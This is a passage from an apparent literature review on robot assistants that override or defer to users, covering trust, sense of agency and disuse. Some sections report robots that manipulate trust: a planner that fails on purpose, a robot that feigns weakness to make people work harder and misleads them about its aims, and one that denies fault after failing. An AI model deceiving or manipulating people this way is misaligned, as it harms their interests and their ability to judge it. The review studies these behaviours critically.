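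The researchers recruited 79 people for ten rounds each and compared this policy with always following the expected plan, always following the lower-cost plan, and choosing at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, final trust averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lower-cost plan. The trust-aware robot's advantage over each of the other two was significant in one-tailed tests. Trust grew fastest when the robot always followed the expected plan, but this greatly increased the combined cost of the robot's actions and the person's monitoring.

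The size of that saving is uncertain. The reported test statistic for cost (t = 9.63) is about three times as large as the reported averages and standard deviations imply, although the difference would probably still be significant. The researchers also excluded everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. The reported tests suggest that this removed between a quarter and a third of the people in the main comparisons. But people who hardly watched the robot may have relied on it most, and the results provide little information about them.

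### When the robot may be wrong

The mutual-adaptation model assumes that the robot knows which bottle is better. Zahedi and colleagues also assume that their robot understands the task correctly, and warn that if it doesn't, it should not try to win complete trust.

Dropping this assumption changes the bottle example considerably. Suppose the robot has a probability p of being wrong about which bottle is better, and that a switch gains one point if the robot is right and loses one if it is wrong. The expected gain from a switch is then 1 − 2p instead of 1. If the robot is wrong 20% of the time, the gain is 0.6, and the person's α must be above 0.53 for insisting to be worthwhile. Once the robot is wrong more than 34% of the time, insisting isn't worthwhile even with someone who would switch immediately.

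*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this question mathematically. In the model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it must learn from the orders. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they usually order what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

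Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. It can do better because earlier orders reveal what the person values, which lets the robot recognise a later order as a mistake. The more mistakes someone makes, the more they eventually gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys, though the robot also takes longer to learn from their orders.

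The result reverses when the robot's list of what people care about is incomplete. Suppose three bottles stand on a table. The second is heavier and farther away than the first, and the third is heavier and farther away than the second by the same amounts. A robot that considers only weight and distance can explain a preference for the first bottle by inferring that the person likes light, close bottles, or a preference for the third by inferring the opposite. No combination of preferences about weight and distance makes the second bottle the single best choice. If the person asks for it because it contains their medicine, the robot will treat the request as a mistake however many times they repeat it.

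In the researchers' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always followed orders. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

The researchers also propose a way for the robot to check its list for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it can make sense of each one taken alone. With the learning method they recommend, it nearly always should be able to. If it often can't, the list is probably incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the results of the others.

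The argument is a limited guide to shared autonomy because Milli and colleagues did not test people, and real mistakes may follow patterns that random noise doesn't capture. For example, the robot would mistake someone who always underestimates weight for someone who likes heavy bottles. Disobedience also has no effect on trust in the model, where people keep giving orders however often the robot ignores them. But this strengthens the case for obedience in one way, because a robot that might have misunderstood what people want would have a good reason to defer even if overriding them never annoyed them.

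### When the robot takes advantage of trust

A robot that can predict how its actions affect a person's trust can also use that trust to influence what the person does. Chen and colleagues' planning software did this without anyone programming it to. In a simulated version of their task, they gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so each attempt would lose 7.8 points on average. They also let it fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they would probably stop it when it reached for the glass.

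Failing on purpose brought the person's trust closer to what the robot deserved, and the team scored slightly more than with a robot that tried to maximise trust (−1.36 against −1.65). It also meant manipulating the person. The researchers chose this method because their robot arm couldn't speak, and a robot that could warn people about the glass would have needed it less. They did not test deliberate failure on real participants.

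There the robot and the person at least wanted the same thing. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider what happens when their goals differ. They define a trusting person as someone who assumes that the robot is pursuing its own goal and isn't acting to influence them. This definition is narrower than the attitude that questionnaires measure.

In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, and can carry at most two. Both earn a point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for effort in each round, equal to the square of the number of plates they carry times 0.2 for the robot or 0.25 for the person. If the person knows that the robot finds carrying easy, the robot brings two plates in each round. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person scores 4 without carrying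 any.

But suppose the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A trusting person concludes that carrying must be hard for it, and brings two plates in the second round. The table now has three plates. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. By pretending to be weaker than it is, the robot has raised its own score by 0.4 and lowered the person's by 2. A fully rational person who already thought the robot probably found carrying easy would not be fooled, but one with no idea beforehand would still carry the plates.

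Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers balance a simulated pole together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by tipping the pole off balance, to make the person do more of the work. People put in significantly more effort with the second version (p < 0.001), although the pole stayed upright for less time. The second version also misled them about its aims. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright was 5.60 for the first version and 3.45 for the second, though they felt they understood both versions' aims about equally well. The study shows that a robot can influence people this way, but it had only ten participants and used a simple rule for when to tip the pole, so it doesn't show how well this would work elsewhere.

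The researchers see a use for this in rehabilitation, where patients may recover less if a robot does too much for them. In a simulated table-pushing task, the misleading robot reduced the person's total costs as well as its own. But the experiment did not measure whether people still trusted the robot afterwards, or how they felt once they learned what it had been doing. It also did not compare the misleading robot with one that openly told people it would hold back so that they did more of the work.

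## Does trust depend on whether people see the result?

People seem to trust a disobedient robot more when they can see that it got them a better result by disobeying. Participants in the table-clearing experiment could not see this, because the better bottle was better only in the robot's software. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) compared robots whose disobedience improved the result with robots whose disobedience did not affect it.

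### Disobedience that pays

In four online experiments, participants played a game in which they chose a box for an on-screen robot to collect, and each box was worth points. Participants read that some of the robots were autonomous and could disobey. The "helpful" robot sometimes ignored the person's choice and collected a box worth more points. The "same-outcome" robot also disobeyed, but this did not change how many points the person got.

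The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that behaved randomly. The last two instead used two kinds of helpful robot, one that disobeyed to win extra points and one that disobeyed to avoid losing points.

The researchers measured trust with a trust game after the task. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to give a partner, the amount is multiplied, and the partner decides how much to give back. Giving more shows more trust. The game comes closer to measuring reliance than a questionnaire does, because people have to risk something on the robot, but it doesn't measure whether they would use the robot again.

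Helpful disobedience generally earned more trust than same-outcome disobedience, except when the robot did not reliably avoid losses. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the samples were modest. The p-values in the paper's *Supplementary Materials S3* imply about 40 people in each experiment, all of whom rated every robot.

In the table-clearing experiment, people saw no difference in the outcome when the robot arm overrode their choice, so their low trust in it may reflect a reaction to being overridden for no apparent benefit more than to being overridden in general.

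The exception for unreliable loss avoidance matters for a robot arm, which would often override someone to prevent an accident. If a person chooses the left bottle but it is too heavy, and the arm takes the right-hand one instead, nothing falls. The person sees only that they didn't get the bottle they chose. Points in a game can make the benefit of an override obvious, but a person at a table may not be able to tell a successful override from a pointless one. If the arm drops the right-hand bottle, the person loses both their choice and the benefit that was supposed to justify overriding it.

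### Did people trust the helpful robot more than an obedient one?

A designer choosing between overriding and deferring needs to know whether people trust a system more when it disobeys helpfully than when it always obeys. The abstract compares helpful disobedience only with same-outcome disobedience. This shows that the result of an override matters, but not whether people would have preferred no override.

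*Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary on Woźniak's website, describes the four robots, which ranged from obedient to fully autonomous. It reports that trust "did not simply drop as autonomy increased" but depended on what the robot did with its autonomy. That counts against the idea that any disobedience reduces trust. But the summary gives no figures and doesn't establish whether people trusted the helpful robot more than the obedient one, equally, or slightly less.

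The supplement contains only correlations, so it doesn't show which robot people trusted more on average. How much someone trusted the helpful robot barely predicted how much they trusted the obedient one. The correlation was −0.14 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. This means people were judging the particular robots, not just expressing a general willingness to trust robots.

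### Trust without control

Woźniak and colleagues also found that trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had. If so, a robot could take some control away without losing trust, provided it used that control well. But trust may depend a little on control, particularly when the robot's disobedience achieves nothing. The supplement reports 14 correlations between trust and perceived control, one for each robot in each experiment. Only two are significant, both for the same-outcome robot, but 11 of the 14 are positive and they average about 0.16. With 40 people, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be significant, so experiments of this size would usually miss a weak relationship.

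Trust was more closely related to joint agency, the feeling of having acted together with the robot, than to perceived control. The researchers measured joint agency in the first two experiments, where its correlation with trust averaged 0.31, compared with 0.14 for perceived control. People who felt more joint agency tended to trust the robot more, even though they didn't necessarily feel in charge.

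How much control people felt they had depended on which other robots were in the experiment. In the first two experiments, people felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one. In the last two, which had no obedient or random robot, they felt more in control with the helpful robots. A low control rating therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of one kind of override.

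Participants' ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness formed two clusters, as did their ratings of joint agency. Woźniak and colleagues conclude that the same behaviour can produce qualitatively different attitudes. Perhaps some people saw the robot as a partner looking after their interests and others thought it was disobeying them. If so, an average rating describes neither group, and a designer who relies on it could build a robot that a large minority of users dislike.

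Part of this disagreement may come from how people read the competitiveness scale. In the first experiment, people who rated the helpful robot as more competitive were much more likely to rate the random robot as less competitive (a correlation of −0.78). Someone who resented disobedience should have disliked both. This pattern could arise if some people read the scale backwards, or took "competitive" to mean good at winning points. But the correlation was only −0.21 in the second experiment, and a misread scale would not explain why ratings of joint agency also split, so some of the disagreement is probably real.

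### When the robot obeys a bad instruction

The opposite case is a robot that does what the person asks and visibly fails. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that most work on cooperative agents and robots assumes they should do their best to follow instructions. Under that assumption, obedience seems safe, so researchers have little reason to test whether it can reduce trust.

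Two studies suggest that trust can depend on whether people see the result, at least when they see that the instruction is dangerous. *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) recruited 60 volunteers from two US Navy centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed attention checks. Participants read about two warehouse robots that behaved identically until a worker told each to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused and explained that this would violate safety regulations.

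People gave the robot that refused higher trust ratings than the obedient robot on every scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its trustworthiness at 3.75 on average, compared with 2.84 for the obedient robot (p = 0.002). The gap was larger on a seven-point scale of willingness to rely on the robot, at 4.38 against 2.86 (p < 0.001). Participants were especially reluctant to depend on the obedient robot for hard tasks. That reluctance could lead to disuse, but participants were only saying what they would do.

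Participants rated the obedient robot higher for following directions and slightly higher for predictability, and rated the two robots almost equally for reliability. They rated the robot that refused much higher for competence and ethics. So people can regard a robot as dependable in the narrow sense that it does what it is told, and still trust it less because it doesn't recognise when it should refuse.

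In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) found a larger difference using ten scenarios with risky requests, one of them similar to the heavy bottle case. In that scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity. The robot either lifts it, refuses because someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Each of the 54 participants read all ten scenarios and saw one of the three responses, chosen at random, for each. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

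These differences probably overstate the effect of refusing, because in both studies the robots that refused also communicated better. The obedient warehouse robot gave no sign that it had noticed the exit. On one 14-item scale, the two items that most favoured the refusing robot were about giving appropriate information and feedback, and they account for roughly half of its one-point lead. A robot that said "This will block the exit" and then obeyed might have lost less trust, but neither study tested one.

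Refusing also differs from overriding, where an arm does something the person didn't ask for. The warehouse robot left the pallet where it was, which kept the exit clear and let the worker give another instruction. The refusals in both studies were also clearly justified. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that if robots sometimes refuse without good reason, or miss real hazards, people could trust them less than robots that always comply.

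It also matters whom the disobedience protects. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a 2023 study by Laakasuo and colleagues in which people viewed care robots more favourably when the robots refused to give medicine without the patient's consent. Those robots disobeyed an instruction to respect the choice of the person in their care. An arm that overrides its user goes against that person's choice, so approval of the robots' refusal does not necessarily extend to it.

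### Who gets the blame?

Neither study shows what happens when a person's own choice fails. Participants read about someone else's instruction and judged the robot before any accident had happened. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked about blame "if something goes wrong", but they don't report the average blame for each response. They also used the ratings to build a simulation, in which trust in a robot that always complied averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation is designed to subtract trust after every accident, so that figure is not evidence about people.

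None of the studies described so far measured blame and trust after a robot carried out a person's bad choice and the task failed. Such experiments may exist, but the case for deference is incomplete without them. Chen and colleagues found that trust fell when their table-clearing robot failed, but that robot had decided for itself what to pick up.

Seeing the arm fail could raise or lower a person's trust in it. Someone who insisted on the left bottle may blame themselves when the arm drops it, and may trust the arm more the next time its estimate favors a different choice. Or they may blame the arm, because they saw it drop the bottle and didn't know it had predicted the failure. If they later learn that the arm had rated the other bottle higher, they might be angrier still, since it could have warned them. An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling half the participants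 the arm's estimate before the failure and the other half only afterwards, then letting everyone choose whether to use the arm again.

### A better result by whose standard?

In the box game, a better result simply meant more points. In the University of Michigan studies, Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang examined repeated decisions in which a person and a robot may agree about the facts but value the results differently.

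In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, the participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for threats. At each site, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and a software agent recommends whether to send in an armoured robot. Without the robot, a threat will injure the soldier, but sending it in takes time. The participant makes the final decision.

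The model describes both the person and the agent as trying to minimise a cost:

cost = w × (health lost) + (1 − w) × (time lost)

The weight they put on health is w, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight they put on time is 1 − w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a threat, an injury loses 10 units of health, and the armoured robot prevents injury but takes 4 extra units of time. For someone with w = 0.8, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, while using the armoured robot has a loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so they should use it. For someone with w = 0.4, the losses are 1.2 and 2.4, so they should go in unprotected. An agent with w = 0.8 would rate this second person's choice as reckless, although it is correct for the person's own w.

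The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first assumed that the person shared its own fixed value of w. The second estimated the person's w from their decisions, much as a robot arm infers a goal from joystick movements. It used this estimate only to predict the person's trust and behaviour, and still used its own value to choose recommendations. The third adopted the person's value and used it to choose recommendations.

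Twelve engineering students completed a mission with each version of the agent. On a trust questionnaire after each mission, they rated the version that adopted their values significantly higher than the one that assumed they shared its own (p = 0.001) and the one that only learned their values (p = 0.014). They also rated their trust on a slider after every site. There, the version that adopted their values again scored higher than the one that assumed shared values (p = 0.044), but its lead over the one that only learned their values was not quite significant at the end of the mission (p = 0.057). An agent that learns people's values seems to gain little trust unless it also acts on them.

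The researchers' model of trust also depends on the result. It counts a recommendation as a success if, by the person's own value of w, following it turned out at least as well as ignoring it would have. Each success raises expected trust and each failure lowers it. When participants rated their trust, the slider display reminded them what had happened at the last site, a reminder that a robot arm's user would rarely get.

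Participants' more frequent agreement with the adaptive agent is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because people will agree more often with an agent that recommends what they would have done anyway. The researchers' own model shows why. It gives the probability that someone follows a recommendation as

P(follow) = t + (1 − t) × q

where t is their trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action without advice. With t = 0.6 and q = 0.3, they follow it 72% of the time. If the agent adapts and q rises to 0.8, they follow it 92% of the time, with no change in trust.

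The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* summarises two further experiments that the team presented in 2024, using the same kind of task. In one, the agent started with no information about the person's priorities, and adapting increased trust and reliance, reduced workload, and made people think performance was better. Adapting made no difference in the other experiment, where the agent started with good information about those priorities. The team was still collecting data when the earlier paper was written, so these experiments may include the same 12 students, and the findings may not be independent.

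The researchers attribute the lack of difference to the agent's good initial information, which left it little room to improve. This suggests that people value recommendations that fit their priorities, whether or not the agent has visibly adapted to them. For a robot arm, asking about a user's priorities at the start might therefore earn as much trust as learning them through disagreements. But the studies assumed that priorities stay the same, so asking once would not always be enough. Someone who normally wants the arm to move slowly and carefully may want it to hurry when the phone is ringing.

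An agent can adopt a person's values and still disagree with their choices. The Michigan agent had information about the sites that the participants lacked, so it could advise against what they were about to do based on their own priorities. Similarly, a robotic arm could take the right-hand bottle because the left one is likely to spill, if it had learned that its user cares more about avoiding spills than about which drink comes first. But the Michigan participants could reject any recommendation, and an arm that acts without giving its user that option might not earn the same trust.

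## Do people stop using a system that takes control from them?

People feel less in control when a robot takes over more of a task, but there is very little evidence that this makes them stop using it. In several experiments, they preferred the robot that left them less control, usually because it saved them effort. Few studies let people refuse a robot's help, and none of those was about a robot overriding a person's choice.

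### Measuring the sense of agency

Besides losing trust in a robot arm, people may lose their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. In the comparator model, one common explanation of this feeling, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and feel less agency when they notice a mismatch.

Researchers usually measure people's sense of agency by asking them about it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had people rate four statements, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Such ratings record a judgement people make afterwards.

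Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. People estimate the delay between an action and its outcome, and they tend to underestimate it when they caused the outcome. In an invented example, someone might judge a 400-millisecond delay to be 300 milliseconds when their own action moved an object, but 380 when a machine moved it. This measure is harder than a questionnaire to distort by giving the answer the researcher seems to want. However, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites recent doubts about whether such indirect measures predict outcomes for users. The studies below all used questionnaires.

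### Agency falls even when the robot is helping

Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm to a small can using the blending method described earlier, with the robot's share of control set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants did not know the setting. The robot's share affected only the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, so people could stop the arm by letting go, even when the robot alone chose the direction.

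Ratings on all four statements fell as the robot's share rose. The arm also took a shorter path to the can, which was how the researchers measured performance; they did not report whether people succeeded more often. Across all the trials, agency ratings and path length had a correlation of 0.52. The robot's share of control affects both, so this doesn't mean that an efficient path makes people feel less in control. Some people at the higher settings got a nearly ideal path and still rated their agency above the middle of the scale.

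The researchers suggest that a robot could monitor agency by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. In the first section's example, a person pushed the stick straight left for the left-hand bottle. The angle was 27 degrees after one push and 43 degrees after two, even though the arm was helping the person reach the bottle they wanted. When the robot headed for the right-hand bottle with the same share of control as it had after the second push, the angle was 114 degrees. The measure picks up an obvious override, but it also counts help as a loss of control. It could also miss an override if the two bottles stood close together.

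Everyone in this experiment was trying to reach the can, and so was the robot. They lost agency without losing their choice of goal.

The same thing happened in an experiment where the goal, stopping a slipping object as quickly as possible, was even harder to dispute. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), 20 people without limb loss controlled a virtual gripper by moving one shoulder, as users of some artificial hands do. In most conditions the gripper also tightened by itself after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds. People could feel this tightening through the shoulder harness.

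Agency was lower in every condition with assistance than in the one without. It fell least when the gripper tightened after 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to the typical reaction time of 380. Davis and colleagues conclude that help timed to match people's reactions can improve performance with little loss of agency. But delays that long removed most of the performance benefit. Immediate help shortened the slip by 25 centimetres on average, and help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by only 2.5.

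Neither experiment included an override. An override would presumably reduce agency further, since the arm's movement would differ even more from what the person expected.

### People often prefer the robot that leaves them less control

If losing agency drove people away, they should like a robot less as it takes over more. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested this with a commercially available assistive arm that held a fork. They analysed the results of 22 people without disabilities, who used four methods to line the fork up with one of three pieces of food:

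- In direct control, the person did everything with the joystick.
- In blending, the robot helped only once it was confident which piece the person wanted.
- In the researchers' own method, the robot helped from the start by moving towards all the likely pieces at once.
- In full autonomy, the robot chose the piece and did everything itself.

Each step up in assistance significantly reduced people's feeling of control. Yet they liked the researchers' method more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006). Blending gave no help 69% of the time because its confidence was too low, so people had to turn the fork downwards themselves, which was the hardest part of the task. They seem to have been happy to give up some control to get help when they needed it.

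On average, people ranked full autonomy below direct control, even though full autonomy was the fastest method and direct control was the worst on every measure of performance. The difference in ranking was not statistically significant. Many people complained that they couldn't choose their food. One wrote that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", and another that it made them "feel inadequate".

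Nobody had told the robot which piece to take, so this was not quite an override, but the result was much the same for the person who wanted the marshmallow. The comments suggest that people minded losing the choice of food more than losing the steering. Full autonomy took away both, so the ratings can't separate the two effects. A fifth method, in which people named a piece and the robot fetched it, would have separated them.

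People may blame a robot for failures even when it does what they tell it to. Of the nineteen people who failed at least once under direct control, only two commented on their own performance. Others said that the system "seemed off" or blamed the joystick or their viewpoint. With the two shared methods, however, people did not blame the robot's software for failures. All of these failures were in lining up the fork, and people might react differently if they had picked the wrong thing to eat.

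*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that missing fifth method. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs to serve food and drink in a simulated kitchen, with each person controlling one robot. They gave commands with their eyes and by imagining movements, which the researchers tried to detect with a cap of electrodes. At the lowest level of autonomy, they steered the robot around the kitchen. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest level, they only selected the meal and drink, and the robot did the rest.

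Participants generally preferred the highest level. They rated it easier to use and less work than either other level (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and it cut the average time to finish from 425 seconds at the middle level to 151. The effect on agency is less clear. An overall test on one of the two agency scales was just significant (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The largest difference was that people felt less agency at the highest level than at the middle one (p = 0.065). These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that agency was significantly worse at the lowest level.

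People may have accepted this much automation because they still selected the meal. But they also had little control to lose, because the software often misread their commands. In tests, it identified which of two movements people were imagining only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 2 of the 15 pairs completed the task at the lowest level of automation, compared with 12 at the middle level and 10 at the highest.

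Five pairs failed at the highest level without running out of time, so the robots presumably served something the researchers had not assigned. Participants generally preferred that level anyway, probably partly because the researchers had chosen the meals, the kitchen was simulated, and nobody went without something they wanted to eat.

People seem less willing to trade control for speed when the task is easy. In another experiment, Javdani and colleagues had ten people pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Constant assistance was faster than blending, but people felt less in control (p = 0.007) and tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One said they had become a little faster but "still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people agreed on the value of strong assistance mainly for hard tasks.

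### Higher stakes and robots that people program

Yang and colleagues looked at the stakes of a task rather than its difficulty. They surveyed 21 people at an American university, who watched a video of a household robot and read about four ways of running it but did not use it themselves. The participants rated how much agency they would feel, then ranked the four versions for household tasks.

The study's statistical model predicts an agency rating of 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user steers, 2.5 for one that the user programs by demonstration, and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one. For a robot that a hired professional steers remotely, the model implies a rating of about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional. Agency ratings seem to depend more on whether the user programs or steers the robot than on whether the robot acts on its own.

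Yang and colleagues say that the programmed robot "highly preserved" agency. It scored much higher than the autonomous robot, but its score of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale and nearly a point below that of the robot people steered. The programmed robot was also described as letting users take over with a controller if they were unhappy, while the autonomous robot could start chores without being asked. People may have been responding to those features as much as to the programming.

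People preferred the autonomous and programmed robots for watering plants and collecting the post. For fetching medicine and making a snack for a child with allergies, most people's first choice was the robot they could steer, and the fully autonomous one came last. This complicates the case for overriding, because a system has most reason to override a bad choice when it is dangerous, and people most want control over tasks where a bad choice could do harm. People in the studies described earlier approved of robots that refused dangerous instructions, but they were judging someone else's instructions.

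### Why did trust rise as control fell?

*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it had more of the control. Twenty-four people moved a handle to make a distant robot arm trace a wavy line, which they saw on a screen along with a moving target. The robot had the exact line. The arm's position blended the person's command with the robot's, and the main comparison was between giving the robot a share of 0.2 and a share of 0.8.

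At the higher share, the average error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres and trust rose significantly (p < 0.001). People also said the task took less effort, but neither pupil measurements nor performance on a second task, tapping a rhythm, clearly showed this.

One explanation is that the person and the robot had the same goal. Both had the same line to follow, so the robot could only help the person follow it. If so, trust should rise with the robot's share of control when the two agree about the goal, and fall as that share increases when they disagree. The low trust ratings for the overriding arm in the table-clearing experiment fit the second part of this prediction.

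But the two studies also differ in whether people could see any benefit. Pan's participants could watch the arm follow the line more closely, while participants with the overriding arm saw no improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been more comfortable with a robot that performed well. In Woźniak and colleagues' box game, people trusted a robot more when its disobedience won them points, which gives some support to this explanation. But in that game the person and the robot had the same goal, winning points, and differed only in which box to take.

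So an agreed goal may be part of the explanation, but these studies can't show how much. A better test would let people choose one of two lines, then have the robot follow either their line or the other one, with the same accuracy and share of control in both cases.

People seem to lose some sense of agency when a robot helps them, even if it has the same goal. Those reaching for the can and those stopping a slipping object both felt less in control with the robot's help. If tracing the line had the same effect, Pan's participants lost agency while gaining trust. Pan's study did not measure agency, but this would be consistent with Woźniak's finding that trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had.

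Pan and colleagues also measured trust narrowly, using only the questions about whether the robot was reliable and capable and omitting those about moral trust. Someone could rate an arm that overrode them as highly capable and still doubt that it was acting for them. The study is good evidence that people can have more confidence in a robot's ability when they have less control, but it doesn't show that they would accept having their choices overruled.

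### What people choose after a robot fails

None of the experiments so far shows whether people with less trust, or less agency, go on to refuse help. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* is more useful here because people could turn the robot down each time. Sixteen people each made 60 choices between letting a simulated hospital robot deliver medicine by itself and steering it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time by itself. After each failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

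The researchers used these choices to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. For a delivery to one room, people with high trust always sent the robot alone, and those with low trust did so 51% of the time. For deliveries to several rooms, the figures were 91% and 46%.

The table shows how the robot's last attempt affected trust. The two right-hand columns give the chance, calculated by combining the researchers' estimates, that someone sends the robot alone on the next single-room delivery.

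| Last attempt | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Robot chosen next, if trust was high | Robot chosen next, if trust was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% | 100% | 61% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% | 92% | 51% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% | 87% | 56% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 84% | 53% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% | 94% | 51% |

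Most people were still willing to use the robot after one failure. Those who had trusted it would still choose it at least 84% of the time, whichever message it gave after failing. Denying fault worked best at keeping trust high, and a long explanation worked best at restoring it. The researchers advise against denial when the robot was at fault. The study had 16 participants and gave no margins of error, so the ranking of the messages is uncertain. The differences in what people did next were also fairly small.

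Turning this robot down was not clearly disuse either. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it by hand earned 30. At a 75% success rate, the robot's deliveries were worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as manual ones. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match them. The score didn't count the extra work of manual delivery, but by that score, people who always sent the robot relied on it too much.

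The link between trust and reliance is partly built into the model, since it infers trust from the choices it then explains. But the researchers also asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, and these ratings rose and fell with the model's estimates. This makes it plausible that people rely less on a robot when they trust it less, at least over an hour. However, participants lost trust in the robot because it failed, and it never overrode anyone's choice. A person who has just been overruled might react more strongly than one who has seen a delivery go wrong, or might not mind if the result was good.

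The estimates also suggest that disuse could sustain itself, because someone who has stopped using a robot can't see it succeed. In the model, low trust can recover after the robot succeeds, but never after the person steers the robot themselves.

### Why people abandon assistive devices

Disuse matters most among people who need a device every day, and the evidence about them is mostly indirect. Collier and colleagues warn that a lack of agency may lead people to misuse or abandon an assistive device, citing Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of automation in general. Davis and colleagues say that agency contributes to long-term use of artificial limbs, but their own experiment lasted about two hours. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that perceived control affects whether people with physical disabilities intend to use care robots. That finding is more relevant, though people may not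 do what they intend.

Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work autonomously. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but at the end people were on average more satisfied with manual control. This is some of the best evidence that the intended users value control for its own sake. However, Javdani and colleagues point out that autonomy did not make the task noticeably quicker in that study, so it offered people less in return for the control they gave up. Lower satisfaction with a mode also doesn't mean that people would refuse to use it.

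When users explain why they don't use a device, or what they dislike about it, they often give reasons other than losing control. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews in which people who own assistive arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. The owners controlled these arms directly but still gave up on one of the tasks that mattered most to them. Users of artificial hands complain that objects slip, according to research cited by Davis and colleagues, and users of motorised hands often complain that they can't feel what they are holding. Douglas and colleagues list slow speed, large size and doubts about reliability among the barriers to using assistive robots at home.

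None of these papers reports how many people gave up a device because it took control from them. Such people may be rare, or they may be hard to find because few assistive arms on the market can overrule their users. The claim that overriding people leads to disuse combines findings from different settings. The table-clearing experiment suggests that an override lowers trust, and the delivery study suggests that people with lower trust choose a robot less often. The claim assumes that the same person would lose trust after an override, choose the robot less often as a result, and then keep refusing help that would have worked.

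There is at least as much evidence that people give up on devices that demand too much effort as that they give up on devices that take control from them. A designer who makes an arm defer to prevent disuse should therefore check how much work this leaves the person. If the arm goes to the bottle the person chose, it can still do most of the steering, so deferring need not add work. If the arm instead hands over full joystick control whenever it disagrees with the person, it could leave them with a task they had already stopped attempting.

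## Does it help if the system explains its disagreement?

More people switch to a robot's option when it tells them what to do than when it only moves, and this may not reduce their trust in it. It is less clear whether telling them why also helps, because researchers have often tested explanations that people couldn't check or that came too late. Most studies also measured whether people went along with the robot or how they felt about it, rather than whether they could tell when it was right.

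### Instructions and claims

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added speech to the guiding robot from the table-carrying study described earlier. They recruited 151 people for the same online video task, in which it was better for the robot to face the door but nobody told participants why.

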